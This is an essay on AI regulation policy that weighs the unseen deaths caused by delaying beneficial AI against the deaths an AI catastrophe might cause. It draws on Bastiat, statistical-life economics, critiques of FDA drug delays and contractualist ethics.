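# Deaths from Delayed AI and Deaths from AI Catastrophe: Which Victims Go Unseen?

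## Opportunity cost, statistical lives and the two ways a regulator can err

When governments decide whether to allow a new technology, either decision can lead to deaths. A regulator can approve a dangerous product that kills some of its users, or hold back a useful one that would have saved lives. In recent years the same choice has come up for artificial intelligence. Some researchers want governments to slow or halt the development of advanced AI because they fear it could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Their opponents answer that advanced AI could also bring cures, and that if it is delayed, people whom those cures would have saved will die. Part of the dispute is about which of these two groups of victims officials and the public fail to notice, and whether that should affect the decision. Both sides use ideas from nineteenth-century political economy and from later work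 on the price of safety and the licensing of drugs.

### The broken window

Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist and member of the National Assembly, published *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* in July 1850. It opens with Jacques Bonhomme, the French everyman, whose son has just broken a window. Onlookers console him by saying that such accidents keep industry going, since glaziers could not otherwise make a living. The glazier repairs the window for six francs and silently blesses the child.

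Bastiat grants all of this and objects only that the onlookers end their reasoning too soon. If the window hadn't been broken, Jacques would have spent his six francs on something else, perhaps new shoes or a book. The glass trade has gained six francs that the shoe trade would have earned, so industry as a whole is no better off. Jacques is worse off, because he has only a window when he could have had a window and a pair of shoes. The onlookers never see the shoemaker, who has no way of knowing that he lost a sale.

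Economists call the missing shoes an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Measuring one requires estimating a counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the decision been different. This is easy in the parable, because the hidden loss is six francs whether Jacques would have bought the shoes or the book. It is harder for a medicine that nobody has yet invented, because the size of the hidden loss is in dispute.

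Bastiat was writing about money, not deaths from delay. His later chapters cover taxes, theatre subsidies, public works, tariffs, credit and the colonisation of Algeria, and his usual target is the claim that spending does good merely because it gives people work. He mentions health only in an aside on bad habits that are sweet at first and bitter later. He accepts paying for protection: if France really needs 100,000 soldiers and 100 million francs to be secure, he calls the expense a benefit bought with a sacrifice. The mistake, for him, is to count the sacrifice itself as a gain. A regulator who followed him would have to count what is lost through caution, but could still find the caution worth the loss.

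The chapter on machines, also translated in Econlib's *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, comes closest to the modern use of the idea. A man rigs up ropes and weights that halve the labour he needs, so he dismisses one of his two workers. Everyone notices the dismissal, but few notice that the franc he saves goes on to employ somebody else. This reverses the window story, because the hidden effect is now the benefit.

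Writers on technology policy have stressed this second pattern. *Bastiat and What is Not Seen in Tech Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives an example. In 2014 the mobile carrier Sprint planned a cheap plan with unlimited calls, texts and one social media app. It dropped the idea after critics complained that favouring one service violated net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike. Because the plan was never sold, customers who might have bought it had no reason to notice its absence.

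### Identified and statistical lives

Moving from unsold phone plans to untreated patients requires a way to count lives that have no names attached. The American economist Thomas Schelling provided one in *The life you save may be your own* (1968). He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and predicted that many strangers would mail money for her. Then he imagined a report that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients would die as a result. He thought hardly anyone would donate to prevent this. Whether people really behave this way is a question for experiments. The girl is an identified victim, a particular person whom others already know to be at risk. The hospital patients are statistical victims, because nobody can name in advance those who will die, only estimate their number.

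In a country of ten million people, a safety measure that lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 saves about 100 lives a year. Suppose the hazard killed 1,000 people a year before the measure and kills 900 now. The 900 can be identified, but the 100 who were saved are among millions of survivors, nearly all of whom would have lived anyway, and none of them can tell that the measure saved them. If the government repeals the measure, the hazard will kill 1,000 people a year again, and no doctor will be able to tell which 100 of them the measure would have saved.

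A victim can be visible even when the cause of the death is not. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) gives the example of a man called John. People say that he died from cancer, not that he died from a decision to stop paying for cancer screening. Unseen victims, in this sense, are people who die or suffer because something useful came late or never came, when nobody traces the harm to that cause.

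Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, distinguish two moments when identity can matter. Before a decision, people pay more attention to someone with a name and feel an urge to rescue them. After it, names may be needed to attribute deaths to the decision and hold the decision-maker to account. A person harmed by a drug's side effects is typically statistical before the decision and identified after it. With a delayed drug, the order can be reversed, because the patients are already in hospital when the decision is made, but nobody knows afterwards which of them the drug would have saved. Hammitt and Treich also treat the distinction between statistical and identified lives as a matter of degree, which depends on how much people know about differences in risk.

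Schelling's distinction addressed a practical problem, which Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces back to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers in a study of how to attack the Soviet Union from the air. The study recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The analysts had given the crews' lives a weight of zero because they saw no way to quantify them, and the Air Force, many of whose commanders had been pilots, was furious. Schelling got around this difficulty by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of the ten million people above would pay $50 a year for that reduction, together they would pay $500 million for 100 lives, or $5 million for each statistical life.

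In 1978 the philosopher John Broome pointed out an awkward consequence of this method. A project that will kill one unknown person may pass a cost-benefit test but fail once everybody knows who the person is, because no sum would persuade him to agree. Hammitt and Treich show that the same problem can arise even when nobody is certain to die. In an example based on their model, two people own $100,000 each, money is of no use to them dead, and a project imposes an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows who bears the risk, each needs about $11,100 to accept it. If they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other none, the first needs $25,000 and the second needs nothing, an average of $12,500. A project worth $12,000 to each of them therefore passes before they learn this and fails afterwards, though the average risk is the same.

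Cost-benefit analysis does not always favour identified people. Hammitt and Treich find that when a safety measure is valued by what people say they would pay for a reduction in risk, better information about who benefits makes it look less valuable. They suggest that the public's apparent preference for identified lives has political sources, such as empathy and the lobbying power of small groups with a lot at stake.

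### Four outcomes of one decision

Before anyone knows for certain whether a product will do more good than harm, a regulator has to decide whether to allow it or hold it back.

| Outcome | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Right approval | A beneficial product reaches its users | Users and doctors, who see recoveries |
| Wrong approval | A harmful product reaches its users | Injured users, their families, doctors, reporters and courts, if they can trace the injury to the product |
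| Right delay | A harmful product stays off the market | Almost nobody; the people it would have injured never find out |
| Wrong delay | A beneficial product stays off the market | Almost nobody, apart from its developers and people who can look at places that already allow it |

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), draws a similar grid. It borrows terms from statistics, calling a wrong approval a Type 1 error and a wrong delay a Type 2 error. In its account, a wrong approval tends to correct itself because injuries lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical review, whereas a wrong delay produces no particular event for anyone to complain about. How well the grid fits the record of drug approval is an empirical question. *The Australian experiment* has nearly the same grid for surgical and diagnostic procedures.

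The people whom a right delay saves are just as hidden as the people whom a wrong delay kills, and they will not thank the regulator either. The critics record a right delay only as a correct decision and don't discuss the people it saves. Some wrong approvals are also easier to trace than others. The swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976 caused temporary paralysis in a small number of patients, an unusual illness that doctors could connect with the injection. If the vaccine had instead raised the yearly rate of heart attacks from ten per thousand people to eleven, nobody could have told the extra victim from the other ten, and only a comparison between large groups would have revealed the harm.

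Given the same evidence, a stricter regulator wrongly approves fewer products and wrongly delays more. More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it adds delay. Suppose a product has a nine in ten chance of saving 100 lives and a one in ten chance of causing 500 deaths. If all deaths count equally, whether or not they would make the news, approval saves 90 lives on average and causes 50 deaths. Approval is therefore reasonable, even though there is a one in ten chance that it will turn out wrong and 500 people will die. If the chance of harm is instead two in ten, approval saves 80 lives on average and causes 100 deaths, so the regulator should refuse.

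### The same choice for AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the trade-off in deciding when to launch superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities. An earlier launch carries a higher risk that the AI causes a disaster, while a later one gives safety research more time but means that more people die of disease and old age in the meantime. Slowing down an AI that would have been safe and brought cures is a wrong delay, and pressing ahead with one that turns out catastrophic is a wrong approval. Nobody knows in advance which error is the real danger, and slower development may lower the risk of catastrophe a great deal or hardly at all.

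How much each error matters also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who exist now, from an impersonal one, which also considers all the possible people whose existence depends on what we choose. Broader person-affecting views also count future people who will exist whatever we do. Derek Parfit drew the contrast earlier, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976). An impersonal principle might be that we should increase happiness, while a person-affecting one might be that "It is better to do what affects people for the better." Greaves (2015), in *Person-affecting theories, part I*, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the person-affecting side, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people."

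The simplest impersonal theory is the total view. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines it as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, so an outcome can be better just because more people live in it. Suppose a disaster killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, the loss would be the well-being those eight billion would have had. The total view would also include the well-being of everyone who would have lived after them. On both views, the death of a patient whose cure arrived ten years late counts as a loss.

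People who accept these definitions still take three main positions on AI. The first is that regulators overlook the people who die waiting, and so hold technology back too much. The second is that the victims of an AI catastrophe are just as statistical as the people who die waiting, and just as easy to overlook. The third is that withholding a benefit differs morally from causing a death, so equal numbers of victims need not count equally.

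## The case that regulators overlook the people who die waiting

Critics of the FDA had worked out most of the first position long before anyone applied it to AI. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

1. When a regulator holds back a useful technology, some people die whom it would have saved.
2. Those people are scattered, and neither they nor their families can prove that the technology would have saved them.
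3. The press, the public and legislators blame officials for wrong approvals but rarely for wrong delays.
4. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore delay more than they would if they counted every death equally.
5. The people who write and enforce AI rules work under the same pressures, so those rules will cost more lives than their authors notice.

Officials don't have to be lazy or callous for this to happen. In a passage that appears in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that FDA staff do the best they can with the job they have. They know that people will demand that they be punished over an unsafe drug, but not over a life-saving treatment they delay.

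### Why blame falls on one side

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates the second and third steps with a boy called Tommy, from Saginaw, Michigan. If the side effects of a new drug kill him, television crews film him in his hospital bed and reporters interview his parents. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors have probably never heard of the drug. If they do hear of it and ask, the FDA can reply that it must hold back an unproved drug until it has settled the safety questions, and nobody can contradict it.

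In 1974 FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said that he could find no case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Williams (2011), who quotes him, concludes that staff learn to err on the side of caution. Schmidt had reason to want fewer hostile hearings, but anyone could have refuted his claim with a counterexample.

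Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, gives an example of the fourth step. In the early 1980s he led the team that reviewed human insulin made by genetic engineering. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller calls the episode typical, but he is one of the agency's most active critics, and a single anecdote can show that the motive exists but not how often it decides the outcome.

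The critics acknowledge AIDS as an exception, because patients were organised and vocal, and the FDA drew some criticism for withholding drugs from them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* also credits the reforms of the 1990s, particularly the fees companies began to pay for reviews, with reducing wrong delays without increasing wrong approvals. So the bias towards delay is not fixed. It weakens when the people waiting know what they are waiting for and can make themselves heard, but most patients whose cure does not yet exist can do neither.

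### The invisible graveyard

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, gave the argument its best-known image. When the FDA fails to approve a good drug, he wrote in August 2015, people die but "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." The line appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and was reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) in *A Deadly Caution* (2015). His colleague Walter Williams had made a similar argument in an October 2010 newspaper column, "Invisible Victims." In the column's central passage, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), Williams asks "who's to know?" if officials keep a safe and effective drug off the market. He later adopted the phrase "invisible graveyard" himself, and in Creators Syndicate's *FDA Policies Kill* he treats it as an established term for people who would have lived if a cure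 had not been stuck in the approval process.

Tabarrok's version is more careful than the image suggests. The statistical study that prompted his post found the FDA too strict about some diseases and slightly too lax about others. He also adds two mechanisms to the argument about blame. First, doctors and researchers keep studying a drug after its approval and so discover its side effects, whereas the study of a rejected drug usually stops. A regulator therefore gets evidence of its wrong approvals and very little of its wrong delays. Second, larger trials cost more, so companies develop fewer drugs. Nobody can count the patients those drugs would have saved, because the drugs never even reached the application stage.

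In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok states the fourth step in one sentence: "the failure to see the invisible graveyard biases decisions in favor of delay." He also credits an economist named Mulligan with the point that when a vaccine is not available, people turn to substitutes such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments, and no agency tests whether these are safe or effective. People seldom do nothing while a product is unapproved, and what they do instead may kill people too.

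Williams (2014), in *FDA errors leave many invisible victims*, suggests that whenever the FDA announces a drug approval, reporters ask officials how many Americans died in the previous year for lack of the drug. The question is fair but hard to answer well. Williams blames a four-year delay for the deaths of 150,000 Americans from idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. That figure is right only if the drug would have kept all 150,000 alive, and many patients who die of a disease while a drug is under review would have died even with the drug.

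Economists have often made this argument, but the repetition adds less support than it seems to, and the record of drug approval has to be assessed separately. Tabarrok and Williams taught at the same university, which is also home to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that has argued in its own paper that fear of blame has turned the FDA from promoting health to merely protecting it. These writers cite the same cases and each other.

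### Which AI arguments count deaths

Writers on AI have mostly adopted this reasoning without documenting deaths caused by delay. The boldest is Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declares that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder." He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the common causes of death that he says AI can fix. He does not estimate the number of deaths or say which slowdown would delay which cure, or for how long. By calling these deaths murder, he also treats delaying a cure as morally equivalent to killing, an equivalence that many philosophers deny.

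In reply to Andreessen, a commentator in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI could end. A reader's comment on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the reasoning behind the first question. If the danger comes from large language models, and medical AI is mostly built in other ways, governments can restrain language models without delaying cures. The commenter acknowledges, however, that a language model might itself automate medical research. As general-purpose models do more science, it becomes harder to slow the dangerous systems without also slowing the useful ones.

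Brian Williamson, a policy consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, is more specific about who would die. More than a million people a year die on the roads. Williamson reports that driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, are 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injures someone. He expects the European Union's AI Act to delay such systems, and people to die as a result. He also mentions a study in which an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17%.

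The road deaths are a real and large group of potential victims. The surgery figure is weaker support because it concerns patients waiting for an operation that surgeons already perform. Williamson does not estimate how many months the AI Act delays a given system's public release, which he would need to know to count deaths from the Act. He still wants AI to be regulated, with the same safety standards whether a person or a machine does the work, and he accepts that a driverless car might start with a restricted licence.

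James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, comes closest to an actual count. In *Important question*, published by the institute, he asks how many people new AI regulations will kill. He starts from the observation that poorer people spend less on things that keep them alive, such as home security and a healthier way of life. He estimates that one extra person dies when a population loses about $75 million in income.

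He then gives a hypothetical example of a rule that costs $1 billion today and saves 50 lives five years from now. At one death for every $75 million of lost income, the rule causes about 13 deaths, far fewer than it prevents. But Broughel supposes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have gone into investments that earn 7% a year, while the income loss that causes one death rises by only 2% a year. Because the forgone wealth grows faster than this threshold, the number of deaths rises over time. In his account, the deaths exceed the 50 lives saved from about ten years on.

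His own figures do not support this. If the $750 million compounds at 7% and the threshold at 2%, the rule has caused about 19 deaths after ten years and takes more than thirty years to reach 50. The direction of the effect holds, but its size depends heavily on growth rates that nobody knows over such a period.

The method also measures a different loss from the one in the first step of the argument. It counts people who die because a rule made them poorer and omits patients whose cure never came. At $75 million per death, AI rules would have to cost $75 trillion to kill a million people this way. Anyone who expects slower AI to cause millions of deaths must therefore be attributing them to missing cures. Broughel does not estimate deaths from missing cures, and he gives no total for AI rules of any kind.

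Broughel makes the point about missing inventions without numbers in a longer paper, *Rules for Robots*. He writes that the obvious risk of regulating AI is that it stifles innovation that could improve welfare and even save lives. His example is European regulation that held up Golden Rice, a crop engineered to relieve vitamin A deficiency. He objects to the precautionary principle, the maxim that it is better to be safe than sorry, arguing that caution carries its own risks and no option is truly safe.

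Broughel also argues that the default should be resilience, which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens, rather than prevention, which means regulating in advance. He bases this on a table of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Resilience is the right choice in four of them, and prevention is never clearly better. But in one of those four the technology is impossible, in another it is harmless, and in the other two no policy can achieve its aim, so prevention could hardly be the better choice in any of them. In the remaining four, where the danger is real and a policy could reduce it, the table leaves the choice open. Counting scenarios cannot settle the default without some view of how likely each one is.

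Other critics of AI rules are concerned far more with prosperity than with deaths. Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, divides the cost of a rule into the short-run expense of administering it, along with some lost output, and the long-run loss of products that nobody develops. As evidence, Levine notes that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and only three are from the European Union, and he names regulation as a key cause. Europe differs from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to regulation. Levine explicitly mentions saving lives only briefly, in the conclusion, where he warns that hasty rules may obstruct "a life-saving therapeutic."

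The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* cites Bastiat but does not mention deaths. The losses it describes are scientists who give up, entrepreneurs who choose safer careers, and a poorer society. It argues that much of what regulation destroys is unseen, because we will never know what inventors would have made if governments had left them alone. That is true, but it is a problem for the argument. Bastiat knew that his shoemaker had lost six francs, but if we can't know what AI rules have prevented, we can't tell whether the loss is large.

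In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that the main reason to speed up AI is that it would bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He is replying to people who ask why he does not look further ahead. He traces their view to Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that avoiding extinction matters far more than saving even billions of lives through faster progress, because extinction would also rule out every future generation. Barnett observes that outside debates about AI, people almost never ask for a decision to be justified by its effects over billions of years.

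This makes the victims of delay harder to dismiss, since they are most of the people now living. But it does not by itself justify speed, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the same people. Even someone who ignores future generations has to weigh the chance of an earlier cure against the chance of an earlier death. Bostrom later tried to make that comparison with a model of launch dates.

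### When an overlooked cost changes the decision

Even if all these writers are right about officials, it does not follow that AI rules do more harm than good. Let D be the number of people who die because a rule delays a useful AI product, and H the number of deaths that the rule prevents. The rule saves lives overall if H is greater than D. An official who notices only a share k of the deaths from delay will adopt the rule whenever H is greater than kD. Overlooking the other deaths therefore leads him to adopt a harmful rule only when H is between kD and D.

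Suppose a rule would cause 1,000 deaths through delay, but an official counts only 100 of them. If the rule would prevent 50 deaths, he correctly rejects it. If it would prevent 5,000, he correctly adopts it, despite overlooking 900 deaths. His undercount leads to the wrong decision only if the rule would prevent more than 100 deaths but fewer than 1,000. So showing that officials underestimate deaths from delay is not enough to show that a particular AI rule is a mistake. A critic has to estimate both how many deaths the rule would cause through delay and how many it would prevent.

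Bastiat's reasoning also applies to the disasters that a rule prevents, so H can go unnoticed too. If the official notices only a share j of the deaths that a rule prevents, he adopts the rule when jH is greater than kD. When j and k are equal, he decides as he would with full information. Steps three and four therefore need k to be smaller than j, meaning that the official overlooks a larger share of the deaths from delay than of the deaths from the product.

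There is a plausible reason to think that drug regulators overlook the people who die waiting. An official deciding whether to approve a drug can imagine the hearing that will follow if it injures people, which makes that danger vivid. But once a rule is in force, the pressure can reverse. Suppose a mandatory safety test stops a company from releasing a model that would have helped a terrorist make a dangerous pathogen. Reporters have no story because nobody dies, while the company knows exactly how many months it lost and can tell its legislators. A rule that works well can therefore seem to do only harm, and legislators who judge by what they see will be tempted to repeal it.

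The fifth step, which carries the argument over to AI, has further gaps. The FDA's caution kills people because no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it, so an official who does nothing delays the drug. Most AI products need no such approval, so when officials do nothing, companies go ahead. Levine reports that fewer than 100 of the more than 600 AI bills introduced in 2024 became law, and many of those laws only ordered studies or dealt with fake images. The comparison with drugs is strongest against proposals to license AI models before release, because a regulator would have to approve each one. It applies much less to rules that require a company to disclose something or that make it liable for harm.

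Interest groups also differ between drugs and AI. The patients in the second step are scattered and do not know what they have lost, but the firms that want to launch an AI system are few, rich and well aware of what a delay costs them. Drug companies are similar, but *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that they dare not antagonise an agency whose approval they need. AI companies have less to fear from a regulator that cannot block their products. They will not necessarily push for speed, though. Broughel and Levine both warn that large firms may lobby for complicated rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

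*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* suggests that wrong delays may be worse than wrong approvals, because only wrong approvals tend to correct themselves. That reasoning holds for AI products whose failures are limited and visible, such as a faulty diagnostic tool, but not for an error that nobody survives to correct. Broughel accepts this limit, writing that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that makes pathogens easy to produce.

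He opposes strict oversight based on a remote chance of catastrophe. He calls this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", the trick of justifying any sacrifice by pointing to a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and he asks regulators to demonstrate empirically that a problem exists before they act. Yet a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and anyone who insists on counting unseen victims must count those too. The demand for empirical proof also weakens his own side's case, because nobody can demonstrate the existence of a cure that AI has not yet found.

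## The case that the victims of an AI catastrophe are just as statistical

People who want AI development to slow down can make the same complaint that Tabarrok and Williams make about drugs, that the victims go unseen. Nobody today can name a person who will die in a future AI disaster, so no television crew can film that person in a hospital bed and no family can testify to a legislature. If precautions prevent the disaster, the people they save will never find out, just as people never find out that a regulator saved them by keeping a harmful drug off the market.

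Patients with incurable diseases can already be identified. They can write articles, join campaigns and tell a committee how many months their doctors have given them. In its modest form, the symmetry argument based on this fact is that both groups of victims are easy to overlook, so nobody can settle the dispute by pointing out that one of them is hidden. In its bolder form, the argument is that the patients are the more visible group, and that sympathy for them pushes governments to move faster.

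Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in the essay collection *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, lend some support to the bolder form. They argue that because people help identified victims more readily than statistical ones, societies react to harm when they could have acted earlier, and put treatment ahead of prevention. Their example is the cave-in that trapped 33 Chilean miners in August 2010. The rescue cost between $10 million and $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per miner. That is not an extravagant price for a life, but it is puzzling that mining companies, the government and foreign donors had all passed over safety measures that would have been better value.

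By this analogy, work on AI safety resembles the measures that nobody took, and a cure for someone already ill resembles the rescue. But the analogy is loose, because the rescuers knew exactly whom they were trying to save, while nobody knows which patients AI would save, or when.

Knowing a patient well does not always make people favour faster AI development. One reader who commented on *The costs of caution* had thought about the question while his wife was dying, and still believed the balance favoured caution, even if people like her would not benefit.

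### Who is visible, and when

How visible each group is depends on when one looks.

| | Before the decision | After a bad outcome | After a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People waiting for a cure | Anyone can name patients who are already ill, but not people who will fall ill later, or the particular patients a cure would save | The cure comes late. The dead have names, but nobody can say which of them an earlier cure would have saved | The cure comes in time. Patients recover, and their doctors know why |
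| People at risk from an AI catastrophe | Nobody can name the victims of a limited disaster. If the disaster would kill everyone, its victims are all the people alive | After a limited disaster, survivors can name the dead and look for the cause. After extinction, nobody is left to do either | No disaster happens. Nobody can tell whether the precautions saved anyone |

Critics of delay are right that a limited AI disaster would draw more blame than a delay that killed as many people, and the argument about blame depends on this difference. If an AI system shut down a power grid and 3,000 people died, legislators would question whoever had allowed the system. They would not do the same if a treatment came late and 3,000 people died for lack of it.

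Fear of blame, however, gives officials a reason to guard against moderate disasters but no further reason to guard against extinction, because nobody would survive to hold a hostile hearing. They do have another motive to prevent it, since they and their families would die too.

The symmetry argument holds best before the decision and after successful prevention. Before the decision, the patients everyone can see may not be the ones a delay would kill. Suppose AI would produce a cure for a fast-moving cancer in ten years, and a rule postpones it to twelve. Most people who have that cancer today will die with or without the rule. Most of those who die because of the rule are healthy now and don't know they will need the cure. Today's patients can speak for them and may well win sympathy on their behalf, but the delay's actual victims are statistical.

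### Identified, simultaneous and traceable deaths

People on both sides often call deaths "visible" without saying whether they mean that someone can name the victims in advance, that the victims die together, or that someone can trace the cause afterwards. Many deaths meet only some of these conditions. Rescuers knew who the trapped Chilean miners were, and the miners would have died together from an obvious cause. A plane crash also kills people together, and investigators can usually explain it, but nobody can name the victims when a regulator certifies the aircraft. Most road deaths happen one or two at a time, to people nobody could have named in advance, but the police can usually say which collision killed them. Air pollution also kills people one at a time, and doctors can't say which deaths cleaner air would have prevented.

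An AI catastrophe would probably kill many people at once, but the deaths might not be traceable to AI. If an outbreak began with an engineered pathogen, investigators might argue for years about its origin and never establish whether its makers had used an AI model to work out a missing step. Some AI harms would also be spread over time. A faulty diagnostic tool could kill thousands of patients in hundreds of hospitals over a decade, and those deaths would be as scattered and hard to identify as deaths caused by a drug's delay.

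Each property affects decisions differently. Knowing who is in danger encourages sympathy. Deaths that come all at once make news, although whether people pay too much or too little attention to rare disasters is an empirical question. Traceability lets people assign blame. Critics of the FDA rely mainly on traceability, and they could be right about officials even if nobody felt special sympathy for identified victims. The bolder symmetry argument relies on identification. The same legislator may both pity a patient who testifies and dread an inquiry into a disaster.

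### Whether a known victim should count for more

The argument so far concerns which victims people notice. Some philosophers also argue that we owe more to a person in certain danger than to many people who each face a small risk. If they are right, a dying patient might have a stronger claim to our help than the possible victims of a catastrophe.

Much of this debate takes place within contractualism, a moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. As *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains it, an action is right if we can justify it to every individual by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only for personal reasons, and we may not add up many small objections to outweigh a large one. If we can either cure Ann of a fatal illness or spare other people a mild headache, we must cure Ann, however many other people there are. A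 utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, would let her die if there were enough headaches.

Ann's case involves no uncertainty. When there is risk, contractualists have to decide whether to judge people's objections by their prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by how things turn out (ex post). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who is hit and killed while walking his dog by a driver who has done nothing wrong. Ex post, Bob has lost far more from driving than other people would lose without it, so contractualists would apparently have to forbid it. Ex ante, he had no reasonable objection, because he enjoyed large benefits for a tiny risk. Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but has since changed his mind, and most contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture.

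Suppose we can either save one woman from certain death or remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million strangers. Either choice saves one life on average, so a utilitarian would be indifferent.

An ex ante contractualist would save the woman. She stands to gain her whole life, and each stranger stands to gain one-millionth as much. Because the contractualist does not add the strangers' claims together, he would still save her if there were a billion strangers, although 1,000 of them would then die on average.

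An ex post contractualist asks who will end up dead. If each stranger's risk is independent of the others', there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will die, and that person would lose as much as the woman would. A contractualist who ignores probabilities would treat the strongest claims on the two sides as equal. One who takes probabilities into account, as Rüger recommends, would still save the woman, because her death is certain. With ten million strangers, there is about a 99.95% chance that at least two will die. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong claims, so an ex post contractualist would then protect the strangers.

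### Frick's defence of the ex ante view, and its critics

Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his cases, which Rüger retells, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. If we were choosing for a single child, the risky vaccine would be better for her, since it is worth 9.99 on average. The same holds for every other child, so Frick would give all of them the risky vaccine.

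He would reject a third vaccine that is certain to cure 999,000 children and certain to fail for 1,000 others whom doctors have already identified. About as many children would die as with the risky vaccine, but these 1,000 could object that the third vaccine gave them no chance of survival.

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) also argues from the individual to the group. Hare's argument is that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and dealing with a group can amount to dealing with many individuals, so we should do what is in everybody's expected interests. A case in *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how far this might go. One person is above a railway track and two are on it, all inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the person above the track off would save the other two.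 This would cut everybody's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so each of them would vote for it, although it means killing somebody.

Hare's principle applies only when one option is best for everybody. That is unlikely with AI, because a patient with a year to live may gain from faster development while a healthy twenty-year-old gains from delay. Some people may want nothing that AI can offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an Amish farmer named Jeb gets no benefit from aviation and is killed by debris falling from a plane. Even before the accident, he could object to a risk that brought him no benefit. Contractualists can answer that Jeb benefits from a broader freedom, which lets everyone pursue their own aims at a small risk to others. That answer gets weaker as the risk grows.

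Frick also considers a case in which people's interests conflict. Jones will die in a mineshaft unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money would lower the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as much at stake. This supports the Chilean government's rescue, but, as Rüger points out, it does not show that being identified matters in itself, since Jones's greater danger gives him the stronger claim.

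The ex ante view becomes harder to defend as more people are put at risk. If 1,000 other miners are at risk, rescuing Jones leads to 20 deaths on average, and Frick concedes that the view "goes too far" here. He would let contractualists also consider the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory has little value if its supporters turn to other principles whenever they dislike its answer. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) examines the same conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many cases but perhaps not in all.

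Rüger also describes a case in which the ex ante view gives too much weight to what we happen to know. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving the people inside with minor but permanent disfigurements. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists must spare her. If the boxes are opaque instead, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of being in a strong one. Assuming disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5 out of 10, shooting the weak box then gives each hostage a higher expected score, 9.62 rather than 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the person in the weak box die, just because nobody can see who it is.

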